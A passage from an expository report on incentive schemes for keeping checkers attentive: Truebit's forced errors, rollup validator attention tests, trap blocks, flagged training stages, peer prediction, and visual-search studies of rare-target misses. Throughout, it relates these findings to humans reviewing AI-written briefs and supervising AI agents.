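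The calculation depends on verifiers still choosing tasks at random. Teutsch and colleagues later described an attacker who publicly promises to challenge every forced error of a certain kind about 100 times and advises everyone else not to bother. The attacker pays nothing until such an error occurs. Verifiers who believe the threat would lose money by choosing those tasks, so the defence works only if they ignore their own profits, while the rest of the protocol assumes they care only about profit.

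Zack Lawrence pointed out that a solver could publish the secret number early to show that no forced error was due. Verifiers would then have little to gain from checking, and a false answer could get through. In response, the protocol gives half the solver's deposit to whoever reports a leaked number, destroys the other half, and chooses a new solver. The same penalty discourages a solver from giving miners the number and paying them to discard blocks that don't produce a forced error. The penalty works only if it exceeds what the solver can gain from the leak and someone who learns the number is willing to report it.

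Verifiers could also tell one another about forced errors. The hidden challenges stop outsiders from copying challenges they see, and the shrinking prize gives those who know about an error a reason to keep quiet. Neither measure prevents a group from agreeing to share the work and the winnings.

A further attack uses private tasks, whose input only the customer has. The customer can secretly act as solver and verifier too, and keep doubling the task size until a forced error pays back all the losses. Teutsch and colleagues rely on forced errors being rare enough to make this unaffordable. If one task in 1,000 has a forced error, a customer who starts with a $1 task and doubles it 19 times spends about $1 million on 20 tasks, with a 98% chance of seeing no forced error. More frequent forced errors would shorten the wait. Teutsch and colleagues also mention putting a forced error in every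 task, which removes the gamble but costs more in blockchain transactions. Verifiers would then have to identify which of the two answers was wrong, since they could otherwise challenge every task without checking it.

### Flat fees instead of jackpots

Forced errors also rule out checking a result by having two solvers run the same program and comparing their answers. If only one solver had a forced error, anyone could see that the answers differed, challenge both without running the program, and win the jackpot at the cost of one deposit. Truebit's original protocol therefore allows only one solver per task.

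Reitwießner soon proposed dropping the forced errors but keeping the comparison. Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, objected that verifiers couldn't predict whether they would profit from taking part. They expected verifiers to respond by pooling their jackpots, much as people buy insurance. Members of a pool might then stop checking one another, so a single wrong answer could go unnoticed by all of them.

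In their version, the protocol picks at least two solvers at random. Each submits an answer with evidence of having done the computation independently, and solvers who agree split the fee equally. If solvers disagree, they go to the dispute game. Outsiders can still challenge, which gives a member of a dishonest group a reason to betray it and claim the others' deposits. The system no longer needs jackpots or taxes.

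A false answer is accepted if the attacker controls every chosen solver and no outsider objects. An attacker who holds a sixth of the accounts has at most a 1/36 chance (2.8%) of controlling every solver when there are two, and at most a 1/216 chance (under 0.5%) when there are three. Three solvers give about the same security as the original protocol's one solver and six verifiers, with three runs of the program instead of seven, but each run takes more work because the solvers have to produce evidence. Koch and Reitwießner concede that lazy pools could be more dangerous in their version, since it gives outsiders less reason to check the answers. They conclude that only observation of real users could show which protocol is better.

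Teutsch and colleagues proposed that each task pass two checks. In one, the customer requests and pays for a certain number of verifiers, the protocol chooses them at random, and they share the payment equally. An attacker with many false names cannot shrink the chosen verifiers' fees, so the threat to challenge 100 times would be much less effective. The other is the original check, which still has shrinking jackpots.

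Their paper gives another reason to worry about jackpots. If the fund lost value, the largest tasks would become insecure and applications that relied on them would stop working. Demand for Truebit's token would then drop, and the fund would lose more value. They proposed creating new tokens to pay rewards instead of saving up a fund.

### What Truebit built

A working prototype, which Truebit has since marked as deprecated, implemented forced errors. It had solvers commit to two answers, recorded whether an error was forced, and let verifiers win jackpots.

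Truebit opened on Ethereum in April 2021, according to Rekt's *Big if TrueBit*. The public documentation suggests this version did not use forced errors. Truebit's *Glossary* says that verifiers run each task and split a verifier tax equally, and that a dispute follows if their answer differs from the solver's. It mentions neither forced errors nor jackpots. The shrinking jackpot was meant to remove the incentive to register under several names, but an equal split with no limit on the number of verifiers brings that incentive back.

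The company now encourages users to move to a newer product, Truebit Verify, which became generally available in November 2025. According to Truebit's *FAQ*, the system randomly selects several computers to run the task independently and submit encrypted answers for comparison. If the answers differ, one of Truebit's computers decides. This resembles Koch and Reitwießner's proposal more than the original protocol, except that customers must trust the company to resolve disagreements.

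In January 2026 an attacker stole about $26.6 million from Truebit by exploiting an arithmetic error in a contract to create tokens for nothing, according to CertiK's *Truebit Incident Analysis*. Halborn's *Explained the Truebit hack January 2026* reports that the contract was five years old and its code was not public. Forced errors would not have exposed the flaw, because they encourage people to check the answers to customers' tasks, not the contract that pays for them.

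The dispute game has had more success than the jackpots. Truebit says the game underlies all optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and accept the results unless somebody objects. Base's *Bond Incentives*, which documents one such game, describes rewards that are paid from participants' deposits and make it worthwhile for honest challengers to take part. These rewards are close to the plain bounty that Teutsch and Reitwießner considered inadequate when errors are rare.

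Truebit provides a detailed design for planting errors but no evidence that it made anyone check more carefully. The argument for it is theoretical and concerns only the incentive to check. Verifiers are computers that compare two outputs, so rarer errors don't reduce their attention or raise the amount of evidence they need to report one. Any verifier that runs the check will find a real error as easily as a forced one.

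### From programs to briefs

Truebit relies on several things that AI reviewers would lack, beginning with a judge who is always right. Miners can settle the last step of the dispute game because a computer instruction has only one correct result. Two people who disagree about a sum in a financial brief could narrow their dispute the same way. But if they disagree about whether the brief understates a risk, there may be no single step to check, and a judge has to weigh the whole text. As with Rahman's contract, someone still has to rule on accusations about real errors, and if that judge often rejects subtle but valid objections, reviewers will learn not to raise them.

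Truebit also needs a known correct answer. The solver has one to give the customer after a forced error. Because only one answer can be right, a different answer from a second party can expose an error in the first. Two different briefs, however, may both be acceptable. An organisation that plants an error in an AI system's brief knows what it changed, but not whether the original was sound. Restoring the original text would also restore any mistake already in it, and if the changed figure was already wrong, the change might have corrected it.

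The largest difference may be in how much work it takes to produce a convincing error. A Truebit verifier sees only the hash of an answer, and the hash of a random wrong number looks no more suspicious than that of the right one. The solver can therefore produce a convincing error with almost no work, and the verifier has to run the program to detect it. A reviewer sees the brief itself, so a convincing false figure has to be plausible and fit the surrounding text, and the planter may have to change other figures to match. If this takes an hour, planting errors in 5% of briefs adds an average of three minutes of work per brief, not counting review.

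## Attention tests for blockchain validators

If checkers have to prove at random moments that they did the work, nobody needs to plant errors for them to find. Researchers have designed such attention tests for optimistic rollups, which accept transaction results unless somebody objects. A proposer puts down a deposit, runs a batch of transactions and posts a summary of the result. Validators, who are meant to run the same transactions, then usually have seven days to challenge it. One honest validator can stop a false claim by winning the dispute game. But as *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) points out, validators typically earn nothing while every claim is correct.

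### One proposer and one validator

A protocol is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following it. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) shows that a rollup can lack this property even with only one proposer and one validator.

If checking were free, the validator would always know which claims were false and would challenge only those. A proposer who cheated would lose the deposit, so proposers would stay honest. When checking has a cost, which Landis calls a search cost, the validator faces the verifier's dilemma and may prefer to accept or challenge a claim without checking it. The validator earns half the proposer's deposit for a correct challenge and loses its own deposit for a mistaken one.

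Landis's numerical example could be put in dollars as a $2,400 deposit on each side, a $100 cost of checking and a possible theft of $57,600. In Landis's solution, the proposer cheats about 30% of the time, and the validator skips 20% of checks and challenges without checking in most of those cases. This solution is not stable, because the validator breaks even overall but could earn about $262 per claim by always checking. The stable solution has the proposer cheating on one claim in 12 and the validator skipping one check in 25, so one claim in 300 is an undetected fraud. Landis's conclusion still holds, because the proposer sometimes cheats and the validator sometimes doesn't check.

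In the corrected solution, the validator never challenges a claim without checking it, but only because its deposit is large enough. When one claim in 12 is false, a blind challenge wins $100 on average, and blind challenges would pay better than checking if the deposit were below about $109. This threshold is the minimum penalty for false accusations in Rahman's contract, c/(1 − q), where a check costs c = $100 and the share of false claims is q = 1/12.

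One remedy Landis considers is a smart contract that rechecks claims at random, but in this example it would have to recheck more than 96% of them to deter cheating. Another is for proposers to make deliberate mistakes, but perhaps only proposers run by the rollup's own foundation would do so, and validators might then check only those. Somebody would also have to pay for the deposits lost through these mistakes. A third is to hide rewards, which Landis calls "Easter eggs", where only a validator who checks properly will find them.

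### More validators, less checking

*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) studies a similar game with any number of validators. A validator who catches a false claim takes the proposer's deposit, and no money comes from outside the game. As in the inspection game, the outcome is stable only if both sides act at random, because if validators always checked, proposers would make no false claims for them to catch.

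In their example a check costs $1, the proposer's deposit is $1 million, each validator's deposit is $100,000 and the rollup holds $1 billion. With one validator,

rate of false claims = cost of check / (proposer's deposit + validator's deposit),

or about one in 1.1 million. The validator checks 99.9% of claims.

Outside money could make constant checking stable. Mamageishvili and Felten note that the rollup's designer could act as proposer and make slightly more than one in 1.1 million claims false. The designer would lose $1 million on each false claim, or about 91 cents averaged over all claims, which is nearly the cost of a check.

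Adding validators makes the rollup less safe:

| Validators | Claims each one checks | False claims per million | Undetected false claims per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 75% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 44% | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Adding validators doesn't raise the chance that at least one of them checks a given claim, since each then checks less often. The chance stays at 99.9%, because at that level the proposer gains nothing on average from cheating. Validators who catch the same false claim also share the prize, so with more validators, false claims have to be more common before a check is worth $1. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few validators as possible, but more than one, because nobody checks if a lone validator goes offline. If two of the 12 are offline, the chance that nobody checks a claim rises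 from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

Splitting a bonus between reviewers can also reduce checking when the errors come from a merely fallible AI system. Suppose a check costs $1 and earns a bonus worth $1.50 on average. A single reviewer always checks. If two reviewers split the bonus whenever both find the error, and they behave alike, each checks only two-thirds of the items, and one item in nine goes unchecked.

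### How an attention test works

Mamageishvili and Felten's other solution is to make validators respond to some correct claims. Their test works as follows:

1. The proposer runs the transactions and picks a secret random number. It publishes the transactions, a value derived from the secret number and a hash that commits it to the result, but not the result itself.
2. The validator combines the published value with a private key to obtain a number that only the validator and the proposer can calculate.
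3. The validator runs the transactions and hashes the result together with this shared number. If the hash is below a set threshold, the validator must post a short response on the main blockchain. Otherwise the validator must stay silent.
4. After the deadline, the proposer can reveal the secret number to prove that a validator responded wrongly. If the proposer's result stands, the validator pays a fine. Half goes to the proposer and the rest is destroyed.

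Validators cannot tell whether they must respond to a batch until they have computed its result, so they have to run every batch even though few require a response. A validator who has the result can also compare it with the proposer's commitment and notice a false claim. The theorem in *It Takes Two* covers only checkers who report "success" or "fail", so it does not apply to this test, in which the correct response depends on the result of the computation.

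The tests can be rare. Leaving aside payments for responding, a validator who never checks loses the fine whenever a response is due. Checking is cheaper if

chance of a test > cost of a check / fine.

If checking a claim costs $1 and the fine for failing a test is $100,000, testing one claim in 100,000 is enough to give validators a reason to check. The fine doesn't give anyone a reason to become a validator, so the rollup must also pay validators enough to cover their checks and the interest they could have earned on their deposits.

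The test proves that a validator knows the result, but not that the validator computed it. The shared number differs for each validator, so they can't copy one another's responses, but one of them could run the transactions and tell the rest the result. *One Node, Two Roles* raises a related problem, in which one operator registers many identities but runs them all on a single computer. The extra identities add no benefit, because the benefits of attention grow with the number of independently operated computers.

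### A test that costs $600 a month to fail

In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes a simpler version called the Randomized Attention Test. The proposer posts the usual summary of the rollup's accounts, a single hash at the top of a tree of hashes. A smart contract then decides at random whether to hold a test and, if so, picks one validator, who has a limited time to submit the two hashes immediately below the top one. The contract hashes them together and compares the result with the proposer's summary. If they match, the validator passes. If they don't, either the proposer or the validator must be wrong, and the dispute game starts. A validator who doesn't respond in time is fined.

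With N validators, each has a 1/N chance of selection when a test takes place. Staying attentive pays if

cost of checking one claim ≤ chance of a test × fine / N.

Lee assumes that a validator's computer costs $600 a month, at the high end of the estimates for three large rollups, and that a new claim arrives every ten minutes. Each claim then costs about 14 cents to check. With ten validators and a fine of $498, testing 0.28% of claims is enough. That means one test about every two and a half days, and each validator faces one about every 25 days. A validator who never checks would lose about $600 a month in fines, the same as the cost of checking. With 100 validators, either the number of tests or the fine would have to increase tenfold.

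Passing the test adds one small transaction, one hash calculation and one comparison on the main blockchain. The test also works when no proposer ever cheats, because the fine doesn't depend on finding fraud, which helps if the reward for catching fraud is unreliable. Lee's *Hollow Victory* notes that Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, guarantees the winner of a dispute only 1% of the confiscated deposit. A cheating proposer can also challenge itself through a validator account it controls, win the dispute before anyone else does and take the reward back.

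Lee considers a proposer who can manipulate the random draw so that no test ever accompanies a false claim. This does not help the proposer, because tests can still accompany honest claims, and validators who check claims for fear of missing a test will still notice the false one.

Lee's design has a weakness that Mamageishvili and Felten's avoids. The contract announces each test and names the validator, so a validator could do nothing until named, then catch up quickly or ask someone else for the two hashes. Lee's model assumes that an inattentive validator always fails. The time limit has to be short enough to prevent catching up, but even a short limit doesn't stop validators from asking one another for the hashes. Lee supports the design with a theoretical model and cost estimates, not a trial with real validators.

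### Fines and trap blocks in a voting group

A rollup needs only one honest validator, but many blockchains decide by vote. One member of a group proposes a block of transactions, the others are meant to check it, and the block joins the chain if enough of them endorse it. In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024) analyse groups in which honest members always follow the rules, selfish members maximise their pay, and malicious members endorse only invalid blocks.

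Members earn a reward for endorsing a block that the group accepts, whether or not they checked it. If most members are honest, valid blocks pass and invalid ones fail regardless of what one selfish member does. That member therefore skips the work of checking and endorses everything. Checking benefits the member only if their vote is decisive, for example when the malicious members are exactly one vote short of getting an invalid block accepted.

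Reynouard and colleagues first add a fine for endorsing an invalid block. The fine works as long as malicious members propose enough invalid blocks to make it risky to endorse blocks without checking them. When almost everyone is honest, that risk disappears and selfish members stop checking again.

Their second addition is a forced error, which they call a trap block. A proposer occasionally draws a private right to propose an invalid block. The proposer later reveals the draw and collects the normal reward, while anyone who endorsed the block pays the fine. Checking beats blind endorsement if

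share of trap blocks > (endorsement reward + cost of a check) / fine.

If the reward is $10, a check costs $1 and the fine is $1,000, honest checking is stable only if trap blocks make up more than 1.1% of all blocks. It then remains stable unless enough members are malicious to block every valid proposal by refusing to vote. In a group of 100 that requires 67 endorsements, honest checking is stable with up to 33 malicious members.

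Selfish members can still avoid checking in two ways. If they expect too few endorsements for any block to pass, they neither check nor vote. Reynouard and colleagues advise against fining inactivity because it looks the same as a network failure. Selfish members can also form a coalition in which one checks and tells the others how to vote. Paying part of the fine to whoever reports a violation would give members a reason to betray the coalition. But Reynouard and colleagues point out that the coalition can expel a traitor, who may then lose more in future savings than the reward was worth.

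### Flags hidden in training work

Trap blocks and Truebit's forced errors are wrong answers that can be discarded. Planting errors in the training of a machine-learning model is riskier, because each stage builds on the previous one and a mistake could spoil everything after it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by hiding harmless flags.

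Training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its data. The protocol fixes these choices with a number called a seed, so anyone who repeats a stage should get exactly the same result. Most stages use the standard seed. For a random subset, called flagged stages, the party doing the training (the prover) uses one of two alternative seeds and commits in advance to a secret list of which stages use which seed. Flagged stages are as valid as any others, but their results don't match what the standard seed would produce.

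Verifiers pick a sample of stages and repeat them. If a result doesn't match, a verifier tries one of the alternative seeds to identify the flag. A correctly identified flag earns a reward, and a wrong report costs twice the reward. There are two kinds of flag because a verifier could otherwise report "flag" after any mismatch. Guessing between the two is wrong half the time, so it loses money on average.

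Suppose repeating a stage costs $1 and 20% of stages have flags. Zhao and colleagues set the reward above $11 per flag. At $11, an honest verifier spends about $1.20 per stage, including the extra runs to identify flags, and earns $2.20. A verifier who reports every stage as normal without checking loses $4.40 per stage on average.

Like Bob in Ann's restaurant, verifiers in this scheme catch real fraud without recognising it. A faked stage matches none of the three seeds, but verifiers expect fraud to be so rare that they don't test the last one. They try one alternative seed and, when it fails, report the flag for the other. Verifiers who try different alternatives report different flags, and the disagreement exposes the prover. With five verifiers, each faked stage in the sample has a 50% chance of exposure.

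Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image-recognition models trained in 1,000 stages. When each verifier repeated 50 stages of honest work, the check took 6.1% of the training time. It caught almost all provers who had faked some of the stages. In a separate calculation without flags, a verifier facing only honest provers did best by accepting everything. Even when a substantial share of provers cheated, repeating 20 to 30 of the 50 stages was enough for the verifier's own purposes. These results come from software and simulated incentives, so they show that the scheme is practical to run but not how paid verifiers would behave. *SEDULity* (2025), a later design for blockchains that train models, uses a modified version that puts a flag in every stage.

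### Paying checkers by comparing their reports

*It Takes Two* proposes peer prediction for networks that have no trusted operator to judge whether a verifier's report is right. This method pays each verifier according to how their report compares with other people's. Zhao and colleagues intend it partly for decentralised AI, in which strangers use their computers to train or run models for one another.

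Paying for agreement alone would not work, since checkers could all report "fine" without looking. Zhao and colleagues combine the comparison with planted flags. For example, suppose 20% of items have a flag, a check costs $1 and two checkers each receive $10 if both report a flag, nothing if both report "fine", and a $10 penalty if they disagree. If the other checker is honest, the strategies earn the following on average:

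- Checking and reporting honestly earns $1 per item.
- Always reporting "fine" loses $2.
- Always reporting a flag loses $6.

Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist under fairly general conditions, including when checkers sometimes miss flags. For larger groups, they score each checker against every other and average the scores. The number of malicious checkers the scheme can tolerate depends on how much honest work earns above break-even and on the largest payment or penalty. If these are $1 and $10, a group of 101 can include five malicious checkers.

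The guarantee assumes that nearly everyone else is honest. In the example, two checkers who agree to report a flag on every item would each earn $10 per item without doing any work. Zhao and colleagues leave to future research the case of colluders who share what they have seen.

Peer prediction looks attractive for AI-written briefs because they often have no single correct version. But it rewards reviewers for matching what others are likely to notice, so a reviewer who finds an error that most colleagues would miss may lose money by reporting it. The designer can adjust payments to correct for this only if they know how often other reviewers would notice such an error, which may be unknown for subtle errors.

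### Running a computation and judging a result

An attention test suits a rollup because checking a result consists almost entirely of running the transactions. Once a validator has the right result, the only remaining step is to compare it with the proposer's. But Lee points out that passing the test does not show that a validator could win a dispute, and cites a 2024 incident involving a misconfigured virtual machine at a rollup called Kroma. Validators who run the same faulty program as the proposer would also pass, because their results would match.

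Most of the work in reviewing financial briefs comes after the computation. An organisation could ask reviewers at random times for a total they can get only by adding up figures in the source accounts. A correct answer would show that the reviewer, or the reviewer's software, had done the sum. It would not show that the reviewer had noticed that the brief left out a lawsuit, or would have objected to the omission. Deliberately deleting a lawsuit from the brief would test both, at least for omissions of that kind. Attention tests are more useful where the check is mechanical, as when a reviewer has to rerun an AI agent's code before approving it. They can show that the reviewer ran the code, but not that the reviewer considered whether it was the right code to write.

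## Laboratory searches for rare targets

People still miss rare targets even when a bonus or an attention test gets them to look. Psychologists study these misses with visual search tasks, in which a participant scans a display of objects and reports whether it contains a target. The experimenter knows the right answer for every display and controls how often targets appear.

### Tools among toys

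In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people searched displays somewhat like airport security X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) used a similar design. Each display contained between 3 and 18 blurred grey photographs of things such as toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Participants pressed one key if they saw a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, and another if they didn't. They could take as long as they liked but answered in under three seconds on average. Ten people each searched 1,400 displays. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when one in 50 did. As tools became rarer, the false alarm rate fell from 0.7% to 0.06%.

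### Giving up sooner and demanding more evidence

A searcher has to decide whether each object is a target and when to stop looking and answer "no target". In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argue that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an object a target and also give up sooner.

The losses from not looking at targets and from not recognising them multiply. A searcher who looks at 90% of the objects and recognises 90% of the targets they look at finds 81% of all targets. If both rates drop to 75%, the searcher finds only 56%. Making them look at every object would then raise that only to 75%.

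To test their account, Wolfe and Van Wert varied prevalence gradually between 100% and zero over hundreds of displays. As targets became rarer, participants' criterion became stricter and they answered "no target" sooner. Neither their sensitivity nor the time they took to report a target changed. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a change in one overall criterion could not explain these results. Eye tracking provides more direct evidence of early quitting. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking studies, reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as prevalence falls.

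In 2007 Wolfe's group tried to slow participants down by giving them "speeding tickets" for quick answers. Miss rates stayed relatively high, which suggests that haste was not the only problem. Fleck and Mitroff objected that participants may have waited before starting to search, or may have found it hard to watch the time and search at once.

### Slips of the finger

Fleck and Mitroff suspected instead that in many of the misses, people saw the tool but had already pressed the "no tool" key out of habit. They therefore let another ten participants reverse their previous answer by pressing a third key during the next display.

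At 2% prevalence, these participants initially missed 27% of the tools, about the same share as the group that could not make corrections. Corrections reduced this to 10%, the same miss rate as at 10% prevalence, and 94% of all corrections fixed misses. People without a correction key also slowed down by 161 milliseconds after missing a rare tool, although nobody told them about the miss, which suggests that some of them knew. However, the samples were small. Each participant saw only 20 tools in the low-prevalence part, so the improvement amounts to three or four tools per person.

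Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some types of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, found the same with road hazards. Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. They could change their answer after every clip, but still missed 34% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one, compared with 18% when half did.

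Slips probably matter most in fast, repetitive tasks with obvious targets. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that slips explain many misses in radiology, where a doctor typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

### Targets that almost never appear

Few laboratory experiments use a prevalence much below 1%, because participants would have to search too many displays. At 0.1%, a participant would need to search 20,000 displays to see 20 targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage.

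The game had 78 illegal items, and 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these ultra-rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The detection rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer, and this logarithmic relation accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection.

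Players' success at finding an item depended on how often that item appeared, not just on how often a bag contained anything illegal. Mammography has a similar pattern. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one specific sign of it. Likewise, a reviewer who often finds wrong totals in financial briefs may still miss an omitted lawsuit if such omissions are very rare. The game data do not show that expectation alone causes the misses, since players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

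### Showing people more targets

Several plausible remedies have failed. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned half the drivers in one experiment that people often miss rare events and told them to watch for such events, but the warning made no significant difference. Across both groups, drivers missed 57% of hazards at 1% prevalence and 37% at 10%. In other studies, showing participants which parts of a display they had not looked at did not reduce the effect, nor did showing half the objects at a time. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

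Rewards help to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

Only one of seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried in 2007 increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Between bursts, targets were rare and participants received no feedback. Participants seem to have judged how common targets were from the bursts and carried that expectation into the displays that followed. The bursts also increased false alarms.

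Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. The others saw 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all with a T. After each extra display, the program told the student whether it had contained a T and circled any T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, with no reliable difference between them and no increase in false alarms. Students also took about 8% longer to answer "no target", which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

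These scattered displays are planted targets, and the next experiment bears on whether planting helps people find targets of other kinds. Another 160 students looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared in 15 of 150 ordinary displays. Becker and colleagues then added 50 planted targets. When all 50 were the same letter, students became much better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays but no better at finding the other letter.

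This is less surprising given the proportions. If all 50 planted targets are Ts, the share of displays with a T rises from 10% to 32.5%, while the share with an O falls from 10% to 7.5%. Planting one kind of error makes every other kind a smaller share of what the reviewer sees.

A further experiment with 81 students used 40 planted targets of one letter and 10 of the other:

| | Prevalence without planting | Prevalence with planting | Found without planting | Found with planting |
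|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter planted 40 times | 10% | 27.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted 10 times | 10% | 12.5% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The detection rates cover only the ordinary displays, and the three-point gain for the less frequent letter could be due to chance. About half of these students received no feedback on the planted targets and could not tell them from the real ones, but they still became better at finding the more frequent letter. Planting therefore seems to work mainly by making targets appear more common. Becker and colleagues nevertheless recommend feedback, because without it students would not learn that they had missed a planted target. With feedback, students also improved slightly at finding the letter planted only 10 times.

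In displays of 24 letters, planting raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that the improvement came from a drop in targets missed because students never looked at them, from 17.8% to 12.5% of all targets. The share that students looked at but failed to report did not change reliably. Students looked at about 17 letters before answering "no target" with or without planting, but planting changed the order in which they looked. Early in each search, students who often saw a planted O looked more at Qs, and those who often saw a planted T looked more at Ls.

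Planting thus directed attention toward things that resembled the planted targets, which explains why it did so little for the others. Exact copies may not be necessary, since the guns and knives in the Wolfe group's bursts differed from those in the ordinary displays and detection still improved. Becker and colleagues also think that planting many different weapons might help people find weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. They deliberately made their T and O as unlike as possible, whereas two errors in a brief may have more in common.

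In the experiments with two letters, a quarter of all displays were planted, and the real targets were far more common than one in 10,000. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known test cases did not improve sensitivity over the simpler remedy of having two people screen.

Researchers have also tried to change what people expect without planting anything. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and others told participants that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. Participants then found more of the real targets. In a mammogram task, Kunar and others exaggerated the number of misses so much that participants became too ready to report cancer. An employer would struggle to use this method for long, because reviewers who rechecked their supposed misses would find no errors there.

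### Asking for the most suspicious item

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues changed the task rather than the prevalence of targets. They asked participants to pick the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was present. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, people who searched in the usual way showed a strong low-prevalence effect, but the researchers did not detect one with this "similarity search".

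The method removes the option of giving up and answering "no target". But somebody still has to decide whether the chosen object is a target. As Becker and colleagues point out, airport queues would barely move if screeners had to pick something suspicious from every bag. When Gillies and Kosovicheva had participants pick the object most similar to the target and then say whether it was a target, the low-prevalence effect came back in the second answer.

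Reviewers could similarly be required to name the weakest claim in every brief. This would at least stop them from approving briefs without reading them, and a second person could check the claim against its source. But that person would also find nearly every claim correct, and might become just as reluctant to object. The method is more promising if this check is mechanical, such as recalculating a total.

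### When people widen the category instead

Under some conditions, people become more willing to report a target as targets become rarer. Levari and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with dots whose colours ranged from purple to blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%, participants began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Judgments shifted similarly when participants decided whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

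*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback can determine which way people's judgments shift when a target becomes rare. The 51 participants judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and another 600 without it. Half of the first 200 dots in each set were blue, and 10% of the rest were. With feedback, participants called fewer dots blue once blue became rare, as in the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue. Their sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases.

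Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people notice about their answers. People who receive no feedback can notice only that they keep answering "not blue", and may start answering "blue" more often to compensate. People who receive feedback also learn that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, and become stricter to avoid them. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, but only for people who began without feedback. Those who began with feedback kept the strict criterion they had learned.

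*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports the same pattern in visual search. In a search for a T among Ls, 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when 20% of displays contained one than when 80% did. Another 98 people received no feedback. Their miss rate did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms when targets were less common. A prevalence of 20% is not very low, so these experiments do not show what happens when targets are rare.

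Kosovicheva and colleagues tested lower prevalence with their road clips, using 16 drivers for each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Hazards missed at 50% prevalence | Hazards missed at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| After every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None after individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% |

The small difference in the last row could be due to chance. When hazards were rare, accurate feedback after every clip produced the most misses, and feedback only about missed hazards was much less harmful.

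The studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled show the same tendency. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and by about one standard deviation more in studies with feedback after every answer than in studies without feedback. Summaries at the end of each block of trials had no reliable effect, but this evidence came from a single publication. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

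The low-prevalence effect can also occur without feedback. People missed many rare targets in Fleck and Mitroff's study, which gave no feedback, and in Becker and colleagues' study, which gave none on ordinary displays. Fleck and Mitroff had told participants before each set of displays how common tools would be. This suggests that the effect depends on how sure people are that targets are rare, and feedback is one way to make them sure.

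An employer who confirms every correct approval may therefore make a reviewer worse at finding errors, because the reviewer mostly learns that the briefs are fine. Giving feedback only on planted errors should do less damage, as it did in the bursts. Withholding all feedback might keep misses down, but the reviewer might then start objecting to harmless wording. A manager who saw a steady number of objections would not know whether the reviewer was still catching serious errors or had started flagging trivial ones.

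### Watching moving scenes

The driving experiments show that rare events are easy to miss in moving scenes, but each clip lasted only a third of a second and participants had to respond to every one. Lifeguards and people who supervise AI agents in real time, however, have to watch continuously and decide for themselves when something has happened.

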